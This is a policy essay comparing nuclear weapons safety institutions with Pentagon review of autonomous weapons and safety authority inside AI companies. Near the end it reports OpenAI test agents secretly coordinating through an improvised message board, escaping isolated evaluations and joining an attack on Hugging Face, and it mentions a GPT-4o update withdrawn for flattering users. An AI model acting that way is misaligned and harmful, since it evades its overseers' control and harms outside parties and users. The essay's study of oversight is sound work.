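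When Gordon Moe's panel reported in July 1988, the Council was less than two years old, and the panel already thought it insufficient. Moe wanted the Energy Department's member to chair the Council whenever it discussed safety. He also wanted a safety committee under the Council and a rule that both secretaries be fully informed. The departments set up the committee in the autumn of 1989, after James Watkins, the energy secretary, had taken up the SRAM-A.

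The Energy Department was in a weak position to use its seat on the new council. The House Armed Services Committee panel under Sidney Drell noted that for more than three years before October 1990, the department's top weapons post was either vacant or held by an acting official. One of those acting officials was Troy Wade, who had not answered Peurifoy's letter. The council could do little about older weapons if the people who controlled its agenda did not want to discuss them.

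### What the Drell panel proposed

Drell's two colleagues on the panel were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, and the physicist Charles Townes. In December 1990 they welcomed the Council and its safety committee but said these did "not go far enough". The table lists their main remedies.

| Remedy | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| A joint "red team" for every weapon | The service that would use a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed it, and most members worked for that service |
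| An advisory committee reporting to both secretaries | Members of the Council's safety committee came from the organisations that built and operated the weapons, and few were experts |
| An Energy Department chair for safety matters | Two of the Council's three members came from the Defense Department |
| Direct access to both secretaries for laboratory directors | Warnings had to pass through several layers of officials |
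| A burden of proof on those who say a weapon is safe | Officials had treated a lack of evidence of danger as a reason to wait |

A red team is a group that looks for faults in other people's work. Under the panel's plan, Sandia would look for technical defects in each weapon system, and Los Alamos and Livermore would lead reviews of each other's nuclear designs. The Defense Nuclear Agency would examine how the military handled the weapons. Nobody could serve on a red team for a weapon they were helping to develop. A team would first take its concerns to the designers. If they could not agree, the team could go to the Council's safety committee, the Council or the secretaries.

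This was a clear improvement on the service safety groups, where an engineer needed the one civilian member to write a minority opinion. But it gave an important job to the Defense Nuclear Agency, which had warned that retrofits would take money from new weapons, and Sandia would check systems whose electrical safety it had designed. The panel relied on separate staff and a second department to deal with both problems.

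The panel's rule on the burden of proof would have had more effect than any committee. In any dispute, officials would have to prove the system safe "rather than being satisfied with lack of evidence that it is unsafe". Under that rule, the Pentagon's complaint that the size of the safety problem was not apparent would have been a reason to take the old bombs off alert. Robert Barker demanded numerical estimates of the SRAM-A's risk, and if analysts could not supply them, that would have strengthened the case against the missile.

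Nobody can confirm a risk of one in a million for every possible accident, so a literal reading of the rule would ground the whole stockpile, including weapons with ENDS. As proof, the panel asked for test data, a systematic analysis of the ways a weapon could fail, and "a certain amount of good judgment". How strict the rule is therefore depends on the person who decides when the evidence is good enough.

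The panel also thought taking the SRAM-A off alert did not go far enough. The missile was still in the war reserve, so crews would load it on bombers in a crisis, under great stress. The panel wanted ENDS in every weapon and saw no technical reason for delay.

In 1990 the government quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells after new safety concerns emerged. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, the physicist Frank von Hippel inferred from public reports that new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown that some shells were not one-point safe. The government may have acted faster than it did on the older bombs partly because the laboratories could identify a particular defect in the shells, whereas they could say only that the older bombs' behaviour was unpredictable.

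### The Council and the Pentagon's nuclear office

By law, the Energy Department's member chairs a Council meeting, even one on safety, only when a majority of the Council votes that the subject is mainly that department's concern. In 1990 the Defense Department had two of the three votes.

The balance has since moved further towards the Pentagon. Congress added members to the Council in 2004, 2006 and 2018, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Council* section. Only one of the six current members, the under secretary for nuclear security, comes from the Energy Department, so the department's share has fallen from a third to a sixth. That decline is hard to reconcile with the panel's wish for "a better balance of interest", although members may rarely settle safety questions by vote.

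A 2019 law refers to the Council's "Standing and Safety Committee", so the safety committee that Moe had asked for has apparently merged with the one that handles ordinary business. In December 2025 Congress rewrote the Council's safety duty, whose wording dated from 1986, and declared the Council the main mechanism for "ensuring unity of purpose and direction" between the departments. Unity helps the departments deliver a warhead on time, but the argument for having both of them judge safety was that they might disagree.

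The panel had also criticised the Pentagon, where the assistant for atomic energy reported to the secretary through three layers of management and had recently become responsible for chemical and biological weapons. The panel wanted that official to become an assistant secretary, deal only with nuclear weapons and take a seat on the Council. The post became an assistant secretaryship in 2011, but its title still includes chemical and biological defence.

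### What happened to the advisory committee

The departments did create a Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety. ("Surety" covers safety, security and control.) According to the Federal Register's *Renewal of the Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2000), the committee had four to seven members and advised both secretaries, much as the panel had wanted.

In 1995 the committee warned that the Air Force was losing focus on its bombers' nuclear role. Strategic Air Command no longer existed, and the command that had taken over the bombers had stopped inspecting their readiness for nuclear missions. The committee also thought the Pentagon's senior nuclear official had too many other responsibilities.

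On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana, with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew believed the missiles carried no nuclear warheads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how this happened. Staff at Minot had changed the plan for which missiles to move, but not the documents that crews used each day. The crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly, and three more groups then failed to make their required checks. Crews had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 crews at Minot used only a sheet of paper.

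The missiles' W80-1 warheads had both ENDS and IHE. If the bomber had caught fire, these features would have given protection that the SRAM-A lacked, even though nobody on board knew the warheads were there. The procedures had failed four times in a row, which is a good argument for building safety into a weapon.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the department had been receiving credible warnings for at least a decade, with little lasting response. It quoted the committee's 1995 report as one of those warnings. The committee had identified the underlying neglect twelve years before this mistake, although it had not predicted the mistake itself and had written about readiness and expertise as much as safety. Its access to the secretaries had allowed it to raise its concerns with them, but the bomber force continued to lose nuclear expertise.

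By then the committee no longer existed. A task force of the Defense Science Board succeeded it, and the board's *About the DSB* page still listed a subcommittee on nuclear weapons surety in May 2025. The Energy Department has a separate body, which advises the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under that agency's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2025). Both departments therefore still get outside advice, but apparently no single committee is now responsible for advising both secretaries.

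### The annual assessment

Laboratory directors gained more than the panel had asked for. A November 1997 law barred the president's representatives from punishing or constraining a director for giving individual views on the stockpile to the president, the National Security Council or Congress. The 1997 wording appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability* section, which Congress revised in 2013. The 1997 law would have protected Sandia's president if he had gone to Congress about the SRAM-A. It named directors and a few other senior officials, so it would not have covered Peurifoy, a vice president.

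In 1989, Irwin Welber of Sandia softened his letter to keep good relations with the office above him. Permission to speak would not have solved this problem, because a director in that position needs a reason for writing that keeps anyone from taking the letter as a hostile act.

The annual assessment, which Congress put into law in December 2002, provides one. Under the U.S. Code, the heads of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command must each assess, every year, the weapons for which they are responsible. The assessments cover safety, reliability, performance and military effectiveness. The timetable is strict:

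- By 1 December, each official reports to the relevant secretary and to the Nuclear Weapons Council.
- By 1 February, the secretaries send every report to the president "without change". They may add comments and conclusions of their own.
- By 15 March, the president forwards the material to Congress.
- If the president misses that date, the officials who wrote the reports must brief the congressional defense committees by 30 March.

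A laboratory head's finding should therefore reach Congress within four months. In 1989 the departments spent about three months arguing over what to tell the president about the SRAM-A. Today the Pentagon could still disagree with Sandia, but only in a separate comment alongside Sandia's own words.

The law also requires each laboratory head to use at least one red team, with experts from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. These teams are weaker than the ones Drell's panel designed. They report to the laboratory head whose assessment they are challenging, and the law gives them no route to the Council or the secretaries. The Defense Department does not have to take part, so a team may include nobody who knows how crews handle the weapon. But the head must include a summary of the team's findings in the report, which makes it harder to hide a serious objection.

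An honest assessment still depends on the laboratory director, and outsiders cannot judge how frank the reports are because they are classified. Much of each report must address whether the country needs to resume underground nuclear tests, which concerns performance as much as safety. The assessment law does not require anyone to withdraw a weapon that a director considers unsafe. Officials must now state their view of each weapon every year, which comes close to the panel's rule on proof, but the weapon stays in service while critics argue that it is unsafe.

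### The Trident W88

The W88 was the hardest case the panel considered, because it was new. It is one of the warheads of the Trident II submarine missile, and it has enhanced nuclear detonation safety but lacks insensitive high explosive and a fire-resistant pit. Up to eight warheads sit in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate.

The panel worried about an accident during loading. If a crane dropped a missile and the motor detonated, fragments could set off the explosive in the warheads and scatter plutonium. The accident might even produce a nuclear yield, because several fragments might hit one warhead at once, and one-point safety covers only a detonation that starts at a single point.

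The Navy favored the design because in 1983 it wanted the longest possible range with a full load of eight warheads. Using the bulkier IHE would have meant modestly cutting each warhead's yield, giving up perhaps 10 per cent of the missile's range, or carrying seven warheads instead of eight. A shorter range would leave a submarine less ocean to hide in. Officials also judged that IHE would add almost no safety, since the Navy handled these missiles at isolated sites.

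A safer propellant would have reduced the missile's range less. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990), an extract from the panel's report, Drell, Foster and Townes estimated that changing the propellant in the third stage alone would shorten the range by 100 to 150 nautical miles, or under 4 per cent. They also expected arms treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With fewer warheads, a missile with IHE and the safer propellant could fly farther than the existing missile did with eight.

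By 1990, W88 production had stopped early in its run because the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores, had shut down in late 1989. The panel asked the government to decide quickly whether to resume production or use the pause to redesign the missile, but it did not recommend either option. It said the data for a credible analysis of the W88's safety did not yet exist. By the panel's own rule, that should have counted against the warhead, but the panel did not ask the Navy to stop deploying it.

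Almost at once, the Navy began attaching the warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube. Kidder wrote that this removed any possibility that a propellant explosion during loading would set off the warheads. The change did not reduce the missile's range or require new hardware. However, it offered no protection against accidents at other times, and Kidder did not regard it as a substitute for IHE.

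A redesign would also have needed nuclear tests. In December 1991 Kidder gave these estimates:

| Option | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| Resume production of the W88 unchanged, with Rocky Flats open | 1 |
| Replace it with the W89, the warhead designed for the cancelled SRAM II | 3–4 |
| Replace it with a new design using IHE | About 5 |
| Give all three remaining types of ballistic missile warhead IHE and fire-resistant pits | 11–13 |

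These numbers mattered because many members of Congress wanted a ban on all nuclear tests. Safety had become the weapons laboratories' leading argument against a ban, as von Hippel pointed out, so people who disagreed about testing had reasons to disagree about the warhead too. Von Hippel thought Kidder and the panel largely agreed on the existing dangers. They differed over how far to go in removing them, partly because Kidder valued a test ban and the panel had not considered one. Kidder's figures suggest that safer warheads and a test ban were compatible if the government acted quickly, since it could have run a few tests before a ban.

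The government had not acted by the time President Bush ended W88 production in January 1992 and the United States stopped nuclear testing that September. From then on, a safer warhead would have meant replacing existing weapons with a design that nobody could test in its final form. That was the situation in 1993, when John Deutch held that IHE in the W88 was not worth more than $3 billion.

Was he right? At the panel's minimum of half a billion dollars per warhead, cleaning up after the explosive in all eight detonated would cost at least $4 billion. At that figure, spending $3 billion on IHE would pay only if the chance of such an accident over the missile's life were

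$3 billion / $4 billion = 75 per cent.

If the accident also closed a submarine base and cost $50 billion in all, the break-even chance would be 6 per cent. Both break-even chances are far higher than the chance of an accident that anyone had reason to expect once crews stopped loading missiles with the warheads attached. The possibility of a nuclear yield would change the calculation, but the new loading procedure had dealt with the most obvious way that could happen.

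Keeping the W88 was a more reasonable decision than keeping the SRAM-A on alert. The warhead already had ENDS, a cheap change in procedure had removed the worst known danger, and the remaining risk was mainly plutonium dispersal. The case for IHE had been much stronger in 1983, when the Navy could have had it by giving up one warhead in eight. Treaty limits later reduced the usual load on a Trident missile to about four or five warheads anyway.

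The W88 is still in service in 2026. A refurbishment programme that delivered its first warhead in 2021 replaced the ageing explosive with new conventional explosive. The planned successor, the W93, is in development and not due to enter production until the mid-2030s. Officials say its nuclear components will draw on designs the laboratories tested before 1992, so that it will not need tests of its own. Even if the W93 uses insensitive high explosive and arrives on schedule, W88s with conventional explosive will have been at sea for more than forty years by then.

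## Who can hold back an unsafe military AI system?

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve new autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, and any one of them can refuse. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement if the need is urgent. The Pentagon's testers can report that a weapon is unsafe but cannot keep it out of service. After that, only the armed service that owns the weapon, or someone above it, can order a change. No second department has to agree, although two departments were supposed to judge the safety of nuclear weapons.

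### The senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets the rules for autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development starts. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again before it enters service, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

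The reviewers must confirm that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or get the operator's input. The services must have tested it under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

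The directive's requirement for senior review has broad exceptions. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the review, even if software found and ranked the targets. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming equipment, such as missiles, are also exempt. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or software that is not a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Under the present rules, a language model that drew up a target list for an officer to choose from would probably not need the review, although a mistake in the list could kill the wrong people.

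Any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. According to a summary in the policy database AGORA, legislators have drafted a requirement that the department tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

It is hard to know whether the review has stopped dangerous designs early or has never stopped anything. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that, as of 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed to go through it. When the current version came out, reporters asked which systems the review had covered, but the department would not discuss any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

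The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The department does not seem to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best guide. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee also approved a draft defence bill that would write the review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

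### The testing office

The services test their own weapons, and the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks their work. Congress strengthened the office's powers in 1986, after the Army ran unrealistic tests of how well its Bradley fighting vehicle would survive an attack, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. For autonomous weapons, the office sets standards for realistic testing and judges whether the systems it oversees have met them. It can reject a test plan for a major programme. But the director does not approve these weapons, and has only a representative on the working group that advises the officials who do.

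On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its civilian staff to 30. The office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons.

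The number of authorised civilian posts fell further, from 126 to 30, while the list of programmes the office oversees shrank from 265 to 173. (A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) gives both sets of figures.) The workload per authorised civilian post therefore rose from

265 / 126 ≈ 2.1 programmes to 173 / 30 ≈ 5.8.

Many of the 126 posts were empty, so the load on the people working there rose less, from about 3.2 programmes each. Some of the earlier work may well have been redundant. But *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the cuts had left the office less able to oversee even the shorter list. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes each, some in fields they did not know. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported the auditors' warning that troops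 could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

The office oversees the Pentagon's fastest-moving programmes least. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to service, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. The Senate committee's bill would give the office new duties for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon asked the same year to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

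The office also lost senior civilians who had dealt with the services' programme leaders as near equals. The auditors thought this had made the office seem less relevant to the services, a problem Sandia's engineers had also faced.

A dissenting tester's best hope is to persuade the director, who by law can take a concern to the secretary or deputy secretary without anyone else's approval and who reports to Congress every year. The director therefore has better access than Peurifoy had in 1974. A tester whom the director overrules has no further appeal under Directive 3000.09 and would have to rely on the general protections for federal whistleblowers. If the dispute is about a waiver, the deputy secretary who hears the director's complaint may have granted that waiver.

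### The case for speed

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth set out an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to new systems, along with rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can now waive any requirement not set by statute and refer other obstacles upwards.

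Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board could presumably waive its testing rules. It is less clear whether the board could waive the senior review, because the directive reserves that waiver for the deputy secretary. The official who runs the board, the under secretary for research and engineering, is also one of the three who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. If Congress put the review into law, the board could not waive it.

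Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race and says commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". Troops with a year-old model may have a less capable system than their opponents and a less reliable one than the public can buy. He wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He also wants units to try them early, so that developers hear about problems in days instead of years.

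The B28FI bomb retrofit gives this argument some support, since it took more than fourteen years from Peurifoy's first proposal. A board that could clear bureaucratic obstacles in a month might have helped him a great deal.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system may not do what people intend. The strategy covers both chatbots for three million staff and new ways of fighting with AI-enabled weapons. He is probably right about an office assistant that drafts memos. For a weapon that selects its own targets, whether he is right depends on how often it selects the wrong ones, which nobody can know before testing it.

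The strategy also requires monthly figures on how quickly the department deploys its leading AI projects, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems help. Hegseth did not ask for a count of failures or near misses. The Senate committee's bill would create a central record of them. That could matter a good deal, as Peurifoy found when the services stopped telling him about accidents.

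Trump's June memorandum is more cautious than the January strategy. It calls for rapid adoption but also for "rigorous" testing, and orders intelligence and defence officials to develop standard test methods. Congress had already required the Pentagon to create a common framework for assessing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The government has kept testing but made much of it easier to waive.

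### Anthropic's limits on Claude

The January strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military had used since 2024, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the "any lawful use" term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

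Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the official record behind the government's actions as "slim". Those actions included barring defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

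On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other law, which covers security in government purchasing. The judges held, two to one, that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. According to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court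 would probably take it.

The government's central argument was that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a serious point because a commander cannot plan around a system that a company might change or switch off during a war. The Joint Chiefs had a similar worry about electronic locks on nuclear weapons.

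But the argument applies to any company that updates its models, and Hegseth's own strategy depends on companies supplying new ones every few weeks. Anthropic differed from the others in that the government didn't trust it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges suggested at the hearing in May that this was a sufficient reason. Trump's memorandum offers a more general solution by requiring that no company be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

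That rule would let a supplier fix a dangerous fault only if officials agreed. This is a reasonable way to control changes to a weapon, provided someone is required to respond when the supplier reports a fault. The memorandum sets no deadline for a response, and it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

### Permitted use and accidental failure

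In 1974 Don Cotter reportedly told Sandia that the stockpile belonged to the Defense Department and that the department considered it safe. In 2026 the department claimed the final say over how it uses the AI in its systems. In both cases the military held that an outside supplier's objections should not bind it.

But Sandia's engineers were worried about accidental detonation, and they never asked to decide which targets a B28 could strike. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted to rule out certain uses even if the government chose them deliberately and Claude worked perfectly. An elected government has a strong claim to make that kind of choice, but a much weaker claim to be the only judge of whether a device works as intended, because the designers may know more about that technical question.

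The two kinds of objection overlap when a supplier opposes a use because the model is not reliable enough for it. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. Glenn Fowler wrote something similar about the old bombs. The same concern would be at least as good a reason to keep an unpredictable model, from any company, out of a weapon that selects its own targets.

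Anthropic's position was also weaker than Sandia's in that Sandia worked for a civilian agency with a duty to judge nuclear safety. Anthropic is a private company with commercial interests, and its only formal power over the military's use of Claude came from a contract. Safety staff at such companies are one step further from the decision.

### Approving software that keeps changing

Peurifoy's signature on a new bomb settled a lot, because the bomb he approved would stay much the same for decades. Approval settles less for software. Suppose that a weapon's software changes every month, and that each update has a 1 per cent chance of damaging a safety feature without anyone noticing. Over five years, the chance that at least one update does so is

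1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45 per cent.

If testers catch nine out of ten such faults, it falls to about 6 per cent. Testing after approval may therefore matter more than the approval itself. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to test later changes, but a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Many small updates could add up to a very different weapon without any one of them clearly requiring a new review.

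Frequent updates also have a large advantage, because engineers who find a software fault may be able to correct every copy within days, without factory space, new cockpit wiring or a fourteen-year programme. Officials would find it much harder to argue that such a fix costs too much. But if many systems have come to depend on a model, withdrawing it could be harder than withdrawing a missile.

The nuclear engineers also had a numerical target, the Walske limit of one in a million per accident. Under Directive 3000.09, the services need only reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but there is no agreed figure that a tester could apply to a particular weapon.

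A numerical safety standard for a military AI system would be harder to set than Walske's standard for nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon in a fire only has to not detonate, whereas an autonomous weapon has to attack the right targets and leave others alone while an enemy tries to deceive it. Making the autonomous weapon more cautious may make it miss real threats.

Testing a weapon against a numerical limit would also take a lot of work. Suppose the limit were one unintended attack in 1,000 engagements. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon met it, testers would need about 3,000 engagements without one such attack, and they might have to repeat them after a major update. They could do this in simulation, which the directive encourages, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated enemy was. Without an agreed limit, if a tester reports four unintended attacks in 3,000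 trials, the officials who want the weapon can reply that four is acceptable.

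## What authority do safety staff have inside AI companies?

Safety staff at the leading AI companies mostly advise the executives who make the decisions. The main exception is OpenAI, where a committee of the nonprofit board can stop a release. At Anthropic, a designated safety officer decides together with the chief executive. Employees can take their concerns outside the company more easily than Sandia's engineers could, but no law lets them hold back a model.

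### Who can stop a release

OpenAI is a commercial company controlled by a nonprofit. When it restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee effectively has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

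OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, which would make it harder to weaken the committee quietly. Peurifoy's power to refuse his signature came from Sandia's internal practice, which management could have changed.

Before the restructuring, the committee could delay releases. The Decoder lists its early members as a technology executive, a retired general, a corporate lawyer and the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs it. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally asked for two delays, that its requests for more data had caused others, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that nobody has disclosed when or why the committee acted.

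The group also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, so they presumably depend on OpenAI's employees to tell them what might be wrong with a model. Peurifoy, by contrast, had run weapon projects himself and had Stan Spray's laboratory to test the parts.

Kolter is the only nonprofit director who does not also sit on the company's board. The conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit. After ten months, it had not named one. Until it does, any other committee member who votes to stop a release also helps run the company that makes the product.

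OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to judge whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the final decision.

OpenAI had intended to write safeguards for the framework's highest level, "Critical", before any model reached it. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework still dated from April 2025 and contained no standard for such a model. OpenAI had announced an update two weeks earlier and was adding safeguards as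 it went along. Sandia's engineers could at least cite the Walske limits when they said that a bomb fell short.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's experts write a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and what to develop or deploy. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

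Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible, because a company could use that argument to justify almost anything.

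The officer has lost an important argument for a pause. The first version of the policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. An officer who wanted a pause could have pointed to that commitment, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It remains free to pause at other times, but the officer must usually persuade the chief executive to do so.

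Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can go on general release only after an internal council of Google employees finds the case for its safety adequate. Google has no agreement like the one OpenAI has with California, so its senior executives could presumably overrule a council or change its powers.

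### Stopping a model already in use

The armed services had custody of the weapons that worried Sandia, and the SRAM-A stayed on alert for more than fifteen years after the Fowler letter. An AI company usually keeps its models on computers it controls, so it can withdraw one without the customer's consent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later acknowledged that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because other tests and early users' reactions looked good.

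A company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone may have kept a copy. It can also be hard to withdraw a model that many customers or employees depend on.

The most serious recent failure involved models that OpenAI had not released. In the spring of 2026 it was training and testing models on cybersecurity tasks, in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Not For Private Gain gives this sequence:

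- In May, staff noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.
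- The agents regained access to the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The Safety and Security Committee's best-known power, over releases, was of little use here because nobody was asking to release anything. The memorandum with California also covers model development, so the committee could have intervened in principle. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told its members about the earlier incidents. In any case, a part-time director cannot supervise a test that runs day and night. The responders on 27 June most needed the authority to stop the test and a reason to use that authority.

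In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI described stronger safeguards that would guide the pace of its work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a 9 November announcement of Control Room, a tool to track and stop AI workloads. How much the tool helps will depend on who may stop a workload without asking a manager first.

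OpenAI also reorganised the people who assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the company denied this, saying that the team still exists and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. In both accounts, different senior people now handle different risks. That may bring more expertise to each risk, but somebody had to connect the faults in testing, security and the models' own behaviour that combined in the July attack.

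### Reporting a concern

Peurifoy's greatest difficulty was reaching somebody who could act. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its scaling policy to a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the responsible scaling officer. The board gets an update every quarter and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic (2026) has also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

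In the 1970s the armed services stopped telling Peurifoy about accidents. Anthropic, by contrast, must show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, and lightly edited versions to everyone with ordinary clearance. An Anthropic engineer who thinks a published report is misleading can therefore compare it with the internal one.

But this channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, which leaves much to the judgement of two people. If an employee believes those two have made a dangerous decision while following every rule, the employee can still object but has no breach to report.

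California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing or silencing a covered employee who reports a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. Broadly, this means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation, and inform their directors every quarter.

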